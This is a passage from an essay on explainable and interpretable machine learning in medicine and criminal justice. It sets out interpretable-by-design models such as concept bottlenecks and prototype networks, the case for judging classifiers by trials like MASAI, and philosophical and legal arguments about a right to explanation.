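4. When much is at stake, people should not trust a classifier whose explanations may be wrong.
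5. A model that people can read is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the computation.
6. A readable model is often as accurate as a black box.

She concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. In her example, explanations agree with the classifier 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are wrong, so a user can trust neither the explanations nor the classifier.

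This conclusion is too strong if, as Jacovi and Goldberg hold, an explanation need only be faithful enough for its use. An explanation can also be correct but incomplete. For example, an engineer might learn that a hospital mark raises a pneumonia score without learning anything about the rest of the network. Rudin concedes that even an explained black box would have exposed a shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, the word "portable" printed on some X-rays. Her argument is therefore stronger against explanations given to a doctor or judge as the reason for a decision than against those that developers use to look for faults.

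She has two further objections that do not depend on how often an explanation is wrong. First, an explanation model can reproduce a classifier's outputs while using different features. In the criminal records she has studied, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation could attribute a predicted arrest to the defendant being black even though the classifier never used race. Second, heatmaps show where the evidence is but not how the network used it. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

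Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would need an agreed test of what counts as interpretable, but she argues that no single definition can exist. She describes a spectrum, from models in which people can see how all the variables work together to models with only light constraints, such as requiring risk to rise with a certain measurement. She accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert work, but considers a flawed decision worse.

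### Why a readable model might be as accurate

Many researchers assume that readable models are less accurate. Kamakshi and Krishnan (2023), in *Explainable Image Classification*, for instance, write that deep image classifiers gained accuracy at the cost of interpretability. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her reason is that a dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some family F whose error L(f) stays below a limit θ, set slightly above the lowest error possible:

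R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ θ }

If this set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this holds. Suppose the models are curves, and a wiggly curve fits the data well. If the set is large, it also contains all the curves close to that one. As long as smoother curves can approximate wiggly ones, at least one of these close curves is smoother and nearly as accurate. The argument shows only that such a model exists, and Rudin accepts that finding it may be hard.

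The effect depends on noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise makes complex models perform worse on new data, so the analyst switches to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share perform about as well as the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that a simple model usually loses accuracy when it has to copy a finished black box, but need not lose any when it learns from the real, noisy outcomes. A black box always gives the same input the same score, so a copy has to reproduce every variation in its scores, including those that don't improve accuracy.

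Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy problems. Predicting reoffending is noisy, and simple models do well on it. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not noisy, and she writes that very complex neural networks dominate such tasks. Medical images lie in between. An X-ray may leave little doubt that a bone is broken, but a mammogram often cannot settle whether a lump is cancer. Even when the task is noisy, nobody can write a short formula over 100,000 pixels. The argument from many good models is therefore much stronger for patients' records than for scans. For scans, advocates of interpretable design build deep networks in which only the later steps are readable.

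### Neural additive models

For records, it is possible to make a neural network readable almost throughout. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each entry in the record its own small network and add up the outputs. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here x_k is one entry, such as age or a blood test, f_k is the network for that entry, and β is a constant. Because each network has only one input, a graph can show everything it does, and the K graphs together describe the model exactly. A doctor can find the points for a patient's value on each graph and add them. If such a model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, its graph for asthma would show that.

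Agarwal and colleagues tested the design on intensive care records and had a doctor check the graphs. The model predicted deaths about as well as an ordinary deep network. To stay readable, it cannot let the effect of one entry depend on another, so it would miss a drug that is dangerous only for patients with weak kidneys. The graphs also explain a prediction only if each entry is meaningful by itself, so they don't work for pixels.

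### Concept bottleneck models

For images, one solution is to have a deep network produce meaningful entries first. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two parts. The first, g, is a deep network that turns the image x into a short list of concept scores. The second, f, sees only those scores and produces the class:

ŷ = f(g(x))

In chest X-rays, the concepts are typically visible findings such as an opacity or an enlarged heart, as *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) explains. Training requires images for which people have labelled both the class y and every concept c_j. The computer then minimises the sum of two losses over all training images:

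Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j) ]

L_Y penalises wrong classes and L_C penalises wrong concepts. λ sets the weight of L_C. When λ is close to zero, training optimises almost only the class prediction, so the concept scores need not match their names.

This is joint training, in which both parts learn together. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's scores. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels instead. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to classify worse, because when the classifier is used, f receives g's predicted concepts, which may be wrong. In joint training, extra information about the class can leak into the concept scores.

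Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bottleneck predicted these concepts with a typical error of 0.53, compared with 0.68 for a linear classifier trained to recover them from an ordinary network, a post-hoc method much like that of Kim and colleagues. An ordinary network may never have learned the concepts that doctors use, and a post-hoc method cannot add them.

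A clinician can also correct the model. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can replace that concept's score, and f computes a new grade. Changing concept scores also gives counterfactual explanations that make sense for images, such as "without the narrowed joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". This doesn't require generating a realistic X-ray of a different knee. These explanations describe only the model, so treating the narrowing in a real patient might not change the disease.

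When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concept scores with the true values, the typical error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinicians took part. The true values were radiologists' labels, and radiologists use the same concepts to determine the grade, so each correction gave the model part of the answer. In a jointly trained model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error because the scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

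Bottlenecks may also give some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of birds in which each species always appeared against the same kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 48%. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor guide to it. This protection would fail for a medical concept that doctors at one hospital recorded much more often than doctors elsewhere.

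### Correcting a concept for a skin lesion

Dermatology suits this design because, as *DermoGPT* (2026) notes, dermatologists organise their work around the visible form of lesions. In an invented example, a small model gives a photograph of a mole a score from 0 to 1 for each of three concepts. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and a constant of −4.0 to get z, and turns z into a melanoma score with 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

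| Concept | Concept score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Irregular border | 0.90 | 3.0 | 2.70 | 0.00 |
| Several colours | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant | | | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Sum z | | | 0.40 | −2.30 |
| Melanoma score | | | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The model flags the mole because its melanoma score of 0.60 is above the threshold of 0.5. The table shows the dermatologist that the irregular border contributed most. She rechecks the photograph, sees that the border is smooth and that a hair crosses it, and changes the concept score for irregular border from 0.90 to 0. The melanoma score falls to 0.09, and the flag disappears.

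A heatmap highlighting the edge of the mole would not have shown her that the model had treated the edge as an irregular border, or how much this mattered. But the table does not explain why the network gave the border a score of 0.90. The first part of the model is still a deep network that nobody can interpret, and she found the hair by looking at the photograph herself. If she is wrong about the border, her error directly affects the melanoma score.

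The second part is this easy to read only if it is a weighted sum. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network instead. When they replaced it with a weighted sum, the model stayed about as accurate, but correcting its concepts helped less, and they could not explain why.

### Prototype networks

Concept bottlenecks need people to name and label the concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoids this with ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. The paper demonstrates it on 200 species of birds.

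An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, 128 or more, that describes what the network found in that part of the image. A prototype p is a list of the same length. For each cell z, the computer calculates the squared distance d between the two lists, d = ‖z − p‖², and converts it into a similarity:

s = log( (d + 1) / (d + ε) )

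The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. A cell at a squared distance of 10 from the prototype has a similarity of about 0.1, and a cell at 0.1 has a similarity of about 2.4. The computer keeps the highest similarity among the 49 cells, which measures how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the image. The score for each class is then a weighted sum over all the prototypes:

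score for class k = Σ_j w_kj·s_j

In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to the prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The user sees the matching part of the photograph, the prototype, the similarity and the weight.

Training has three stages. In the first, the computer adjusts the network and the prototypes to classify the training images correctly. The loss includes two additional terms. One is lower when each image has a cell close to a prototype of its own class, and the other is lower when the image's cells are far from the prototypes of other classes. In the second stage, the computer replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class, so every prototype corresponds to a piece of a real photograph that people can look at. In the last stage, it adjusts the weights w_kj.

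The network computes the class from the similarities and weights, so this step needs no separate explanation. But the network compares patches as lists of numbers, and two patches with similar numbers may not look alike to a person. A prototype can therefore mislead people about what the network has matched.

### IAIA-BL, a prototype network for mammograms

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to breast masses in *IAIA-BL*. They argued that a probability of cancer alone would be of little use because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so raising the estimate from 5% to 95% would not change the recommendation. They therefore designed IAIA-BL to classify the mass's margin first, as radiologists do, and to estimate the risk of cancer from that. A margin may be circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated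 (spiked, which is a sign of cancer).

The researchers started with 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients at Duke. They left out 579 masses with obscured margins, which are little help in diagnosing cancer, and 41 of a rare type, so the model covers less than half of the original images. When they trained an ordinary ProtoPNet, it classified well on the images they used for checking, but its interpretable design let them see that its prototypes responded to areas unrelated to the margin.

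To correct this, a radiologist marked the exact parts of the margin that mattered on 30 images. Barnett and colleagues added a penalty to the loss whenever a prototype responded outside the marked area, or responded at all to a margin of a different type. They also averaged the nine highest similarities among the 196 cells of the grid, where ProtoPNet uses only the highest one. The final model has 11 prototypes: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. Their weighted similarities give a score for each type of margin, and a second step combines the three scores:

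m = −16·circumscribed − 10·indistinct + 6·spiculated

probability of malignancy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − 155)/100))

The computer learned to estimate cancer risk from the margin scores only after it had finished learning to score the margins, so the cancer labels could not distort those scores. For a new mass, a radiologist sees which part of the edge resembles which stored case, how many points the resemblance adds to each margin type, and how the margin scores affect the estimated risk.

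On 78 test images, IAIA-BL classified margins as well as a VGG-16 network without prototypes (AUROC 0.951 against 0.947). For malignancy it reached 0.84, against 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for Duke's radiologists, but with only 75 masses these differences are uncertain. Barnett and colleagues also found that 94% of the model's strongest response fell inside the lesion, compared with 45% for Grad-CAM heatmaps of VGG-16. This measures plausibility, since it compares the response with a radiologist's marks. A high figure is also to be expected because IAIA-BL, unlike VGG-16, was trained to respond inside the lesion. No radiologists used IAIA-BL on cases in this study, so the study provides no evidence of usefulness. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), uses prototypes of several sizes to pick out finer details of the margin.

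### Removing a bad prototype

If a doctor finds a prototype that makes no medical sense, engineers normally have to retrain the network, which can take days and may not solve the problem. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, use the abundance of good models to avoid this. They keep the image network and the prototypes fixed and consider every set of final weights w that is almost as accurate on the training data as the best set, w*. These weights approximately satisfy:

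(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − L*)

L* is the lowest possible loss, θ is the highest loss the user accepts, and H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. The region is a stretched sphere, so a computer can check within seconds whether it includes a model that gives a certain prototype no weight.

They tested this on a classifier for skin lesions with 21 prototypes. Ten either ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these changed accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned that the tenth could not be removed without a large loss, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Donnelly and colleagues present the warning as an advantage of their tool, but it also means the classifier depended heavily on a prototype that appeared to have no medical meaning. People could see the fault because the design was readable,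 but they could not fix it by choosing among the good models available.

### Readable layers on large pretrained models

Developers of medical classifiers now often start from a large pretrained image model and keep its weights frozen. *DDxBasis* (2026) reports that such models transfer well to medical tasks. DINOv3, trained only on natural images, outperforms specialised medical models on several of these tasks. Designers of interpretable classifiers have adapted by adding a small readable part on top of the frozen model. *DINO-QPM* (2026), a method for general images, converts the features of the frozen model DINOv2 into a smaller set and lets each class depend on only a few of them. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) builds a readable classifier on a frozen model for images of the digestive tract. Earlier prototype networks trained the image network and the prototypes together,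 so researchers could not tell how much each contributed.

This makes interpretable classifiers easier to build, but it also means that "interpretable by design" covers less of the system. People can read how the classifier gets from features to a class, but most of the computation happens in a model that was not designed to be interpretable.

Concept labels remain expensive because the standard design needs them for every training image, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) reduce this need in classifiers for breast masses, breast calcifications and lung nodules. They label concepts for only some patients and use clinical knowledge to set the initial weights between concepts and diagnosis. These initial weights improved concept detection more than any other part they tested. A general vision-language model,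 used without further training, did not reliably label the fine details of tumours.

Other designs try to show where in the image a concept comes from. *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) criticises standard bottlenecks for scoring each concept only for the image as a whole. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tie every concept to a location, so that users can check whether the model found it in a sensible place. In the mole example, this would have pointed the dermatologist to the hair.

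Some recent systems use concepts but don't base the diagnosis on them alone. *VL-MedGuide* (2025) uses a vision-language model to describe the visible features of a skin disease and then diagnose it from both the description and the original image. The diagnosis can therefore be made without relying on the description, and correcting a concept may not change it as it should. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to predict concepts and a diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms. A separate reasoning model then turns these predictions into a clinical explanation based on guidelines. Because this text is a post-hoc explanation, doctors have as much reason to check it as any other explanation of that kind.

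## The case for testing performance instead of asking for explanations

Some researchers argue that doctors can use a classifier safely without an explanation of each output, and that such explanations would not make a bad classifier safe. They ask instead for evidence that decisions turn out better when people use the classifier. They disagree with both defenders of post-hoc explanation and advocates of interpretable design, who assume that people need to know how a classifier reached its output.

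### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The ethicist Alex London argued in 2019 that classifiers, like drugs, can be judged by testing how well they perform, without an explanation of how they work. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the causes involved, but London argues that doctors rarely have such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

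Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other breast cancer operations, because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false. London concludes that evidence that a treatment works is often more reliable than the theory behind it. He adds that doctors' judgements about individual patients often rest on associations they cannot put into words, so critics of opaque classifiers demand explanations that doctors don't provide either.

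If a hospital chooses a readable model that misses more disease than an opaque one, some patients go undiagnosed. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute this in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. London's charge applies only where the readable model is less accurate, and Rudin says it often is not.

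London also responds to the example of the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The model correctly predicted deaths under usual care and was wrong only as a guide to who needed that care. He recommends stating exactly which decision a model supports, testing it for that decision and discouraging other uses. This works only if somebody notices that predicting who will die under usual care differs from deciding who needs that care.

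### What a heatmap leaves open

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued more narrowly against explanations of single outputs. A heatmap doesn't show what the classifier detected in the bright area or whether that justified the output. If a classifier flags pneumonia and the heatmap is bright over the lower right lung, the doctor has to guess whether haze, ribs or blood vessels mattered. She may well assume that the classifier responded to the sign she would have looked for herself.

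As Cinà and colleagues restate the argument, users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they rely on unsupported intuition. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful in the aggregate. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result of post-hoc explanation "ersatz understanding", meaning that people wrongly believe they understand the classifier better. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* extends the warning to heart tracings, where a highlighted segment does not prove that the classifier's reasoning was medically sound.

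Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps for wrong flags usually scored as well as those for correct ones, which supports the argument. Reader studies are needed to test whether heatmaps mislead doctors. The argument is weaker against concept bottlenecks, because an output such as "irregular border" at least identifies what the model detected.

### Tests that would replace explanations

London wants regulators to limit each classifier to tasks that tests have shown it can do, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the classifier on data from several places and look for circumstances in which it fails. Researchers would then compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals would keep auditing it after release. Some reviewers who see value in heatmaps also put testing first. *Artificial intelligence-assisted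 endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, for example, holds that interpretability should support clinical validation but never replace it.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, shows why tests at other hospitals matter. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found an AUROC of only 0.63. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how poorly it performed because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge error rates across a population. This weakens Cinà and colleagues' hope that users will reveal faults by reporting odd outputs.

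Testing subgroups separately can reveal poor performance that a good average hides, but only if the test uses the right outcome. Sánchez describes a program that selected patients for extra care and used health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated a version based on a direct measure of illness, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original program predicted costs accurately, so checking its predictions against costs would not have revealed the problem. Both programs used patients' records, but image classifiers can have the same faults.

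Randomised trials are needed because a model's accuracy does not automatically carry over to the doctors who use it. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored a median of 92% on written cases when working alone. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested a deep classifier in routine use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. Software randomly assigned half of them to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, a commercial system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read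 the rest.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) always showed the radiologists the AI system's risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, the system could also mark suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the mammogram without the marks. They had instructions to call back women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, so that they would miss fewer cancers in high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

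The radiologists had no explanation of why the system marked an area as suspicious. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) describes an earlier version, in which separate networks searched for calcifications and soft-tissue lesions. The software scored each suspicious area, marked those above a threshold and based the overall risk score on the most suspicious one. The marks were therefore part of the classifier's output and not a post-hoc explanation. But they gave the radiologists something to check, so MASAI did not test a risk score alone.

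| Result | With Transpara | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial's main aim was to show that the new procedure would not increase them by more than 20%. Their rate with the new procedure was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial achieved this aim but did not show a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers against 93,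 a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. All the mammograms were taken with one type of machine and read at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists.

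No group of radiologists in MASAI received explanations, so the trial cannot show whether explanations would have improved the results further. It does show that a deep classifier can improve screening without them. *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (Raghupathi, 2026) proposes a compromise that would accept performance tests alone for routine functions such as scheduling but require full explanations for high-stakes clinical reasoning, including cancer detection in mammograms. MASAI's result is a problem for that compromise. But the paper also appeals to doctors' accountability and patients' understanding, which a trial of accuracy doesn't address.

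Other trials support the same conclusion. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 685 patients in which software flagged possible growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it, mostly because they found more small ones. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, a deep classifier detected diabetic retinopathy with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, without a specialist checking its outputs. These tasks are narrow, so success at them is only weak evidence about classifiers for harder decisions.

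### Showing how the classifier did on similar cases

Average accuracy does not tell a doctor whether to trust a classifier's output for a particular patient. Supporters of performance testing therefore want classifiers to signal when an output is unreliable. The signal might be a confidence score, a warning that the patient is unlike those in the training data, or the classifier's record on similar cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends the record on similar cases for medical systems. It relies on an experiment with 272 participants in which showing the system's performance on similar earlier cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

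*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes the same experiment in detail. The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant read 40 short profiles of Californians, with details such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model was right 80% of the time.

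To find similar cases, the researchers trained another decision tree to predict where the random forest would go wrong. This tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw the percentage of each group that the forest had classified correctly. If the forest had been right about 33 of 40 similar people, the screen would show 82.5%.

| What participants saw besides the profile | Correct decisions |
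|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% |
| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the participants who saw confidence scores or the classifier's accuracy on similar people made significantly better decisions than those without help. Seeing the accuracy helped no more than seeing an ordinary confidence score.

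Both signals could also mislead. The model was wrong about eight of the 40 profiles, and the researchers had chosen these eight so that the signals were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for four. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the model's accuracy on similar people had 45% lower odds of following a wrong prediction when that accuracy was low, but nearly twice the odds when it was misleadingly high. With misleadingly high confidence scores, the odds were nearly three times as high, though the difference between the two signals was not statistically significant.

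Gurney and colleagues describe the system's record on similar cases as especially valuable when the system was wrong but confident. This is true at most in comparison with confidence scores, because participants who saw no signal followed these errors less often than those who saw the record.

The participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, while a radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer. The experiment included no doctors, medical images or deep classifier, so its results are a reason to test such signals in hospitals, but they don't show that the signals would work there.

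### Later changes, unlisted groups and the person misjudged

One objection is that a trial tests one version of a classifier, at particular hospitals, in particular years. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a version with a changed architecture became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's final results appeared. The comparison with drugs is weak here because aspirin's formula does not change.

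Doctors' performance can change too. Sánchez reports that after four Polish centres introduced detection software, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before. The study simply compared the months before and after, so the drop may have other causes.

The case for testing performance can accommodate this objection because it already includes monitoring. Lång and colleagues, who say that hospitals need to monitor such systems, plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated versions on them. However, researchers cannot learn from stored images how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and counting interval cancers takes two years.

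Groups that nobody thought to test are harder to deal with. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, but the trial did not record race or ethnicity. Dividing patients by more characteristics soon leaves too few in each group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups. If the women screened with Transpara were spread evenly among them, each group would have about 52, and screening would have found only one cancer for every three groups.

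People also think of some relevant groups, such as patients whose X-rays show a hospital's metal token, only after they have found a fault. Supporters of testing can use explanations across many cases to suggest which groups to test. They concede little by doing so, because they object mainly to explanations of single outputs.

More testing of a classifier's performance would not satisfy a person it has misjudged. In the first MASAI analysis, about 72 of every 100 women called back after AI-supported screening did not have cancer, but further examination can correct such mistakes. A defendant who stays in jail because a classifier rated him as dangerous has no such remedy, because nobody can observe what he would have done if released. The classifier's record on similar cases is only an average over other people.

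Babic and colleagues recognise a limit of this kind. Pearson, summarising their article for HealthExec, quotes them as willing to give up some accuracy for an interpretable model where procedural fairness matters. Someone who has been misjudged wants reasons she can dispute, and statistics about the classifier do not provide them.

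## The case that people are owed reasons

Some philosophers and lawyers believe that anyone who makes a decision about a person owes that person reasons, even when the decision rests on a very accurate classifier. Accuracy describes how a classifier performs across a large group. A bail classifier that is right about 95% of defendants still misjudges 500 in every 10,000, and a judge who cites the 95% to one of those 500 gives that defendant nothing about their own case to dispute.

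Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives a detailed philosophical argument that people are owed reasons. One of her examples is IMPACT, a complex and secret model that Washington, D.C. used to rate teachers when deciding whom to fire. Fired teachers could find nobody to explain the decision. She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. She argues that this interest is strong enough to support a right when an institution, such as a court, has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it.

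Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to explain the rules they apply, what justifies those rules and what causes outcomes across a population, with experts available free of charge. Most explanation methods for deep classifiers only describe what influenced one output. Whether that is enough depends on why a person needs a reason.

### Contesting an error

An explanation can help someone show that a decision was wrong, but some errors are easy to find without one. Suppose a classifier rates a defendant as dangerous because his file contains another man's conviction. He can find this error by reading the file. If the classifier never received an important fact, such as his new job, a list of its inputs is enough to reveal the omission. But if the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as which police station supplied the file, the data may be correct and complete, and he can find the error only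 by learning how the classifier used the data.

A defendant who wants to contest a classifier's use of a shortcut needs a faithful explanation. If the explanation names the wrong factor, he will spend his appeal disputing something that had no effect on the score. The explanation also needs to cover the factors most open to challenge, even if they were not the most influential.

### Acting differently next time

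A loan applicant who learns that unpaid bills lowered her score can pay the next ones on time. Vredenburgh treats this ability as separate because it concerns future decisions and is valuable even if the last decision was correct. She connects it with the widely accepted view that people should be punished only if they had the chance to avoid punishment by following the rules.

To help a person get a different decision next time, an explanation has to identify something she can change, and the change has to affect that decision. A defendant cannot change his age or his past convictions. If the developers retrain the classifier before then, advice based on the old version may be useless. This reason for giving explanations is also weak for most medical images, because patients can't choose what their scans show. It is stronger when a classifier uses facts such as smoking to prioritize patients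 for treatment.

### Respect

Suppose a classifier correctly rates a defendant as dangerous because of his past convictions. He has no error to contest and can't change the past. Many people would still think it wrong to jail him without telling him why, because he can understand reasons and respond to them. On this view, giving a person reasons is part of treating him with respect, whether or not the reasons help him.

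The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument about political power. MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises his argument as saying that the public must be able to know how those who govern use their power, and to challenge that use if necessary. Opaque computer systems may make this impossible. But this duty is owed to the public, so a government might fulfil much of it by publishing its rules and test results, without explaining each decision to the person concerned.

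In medicine, respecting patients mainly means getting their informed consent. A doctor can explain the disease, the options and the evidence for each without knowing how every tool works, just as doctors prescribed aspirin before anyone understood how it worked. But if a classifier's score is the only reason for a treatment, the doctor has no medical reason of her own to give.

A false explanation cannot show respect. A plausible heatmap that misrepresents how the classifier reached its result might make a patient feel better informed, but the hospital would still have misled her about why it treated her.

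### Doubts about the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular decision, a right to an explanation of a whole system, and a right based on the idea that public power needs a public justification. They conclude that each is unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or a worse way than others to get people what they need. The example of the defendant with another man's conviction in his file supports their conclusion, since access to the file is enough. Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science.

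Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. These cases are probably more common in justice than in medicine. Doctors can often correct a wrong flag on an X-ray with another test, whereas a wrongful detention may never come to light. A right limited to decisions with no other reliable check could therefore survive their objection.

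Taylor (2023) raises a different doubt in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, arguing that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This is close to London's case for testing classifiers the way drugs are tested, and it likewise offers nothing to a person who believes the system's decision about her is wrong.

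### European data protection law

European Union law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, which organisations may use for such decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law.

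Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding by themselves.

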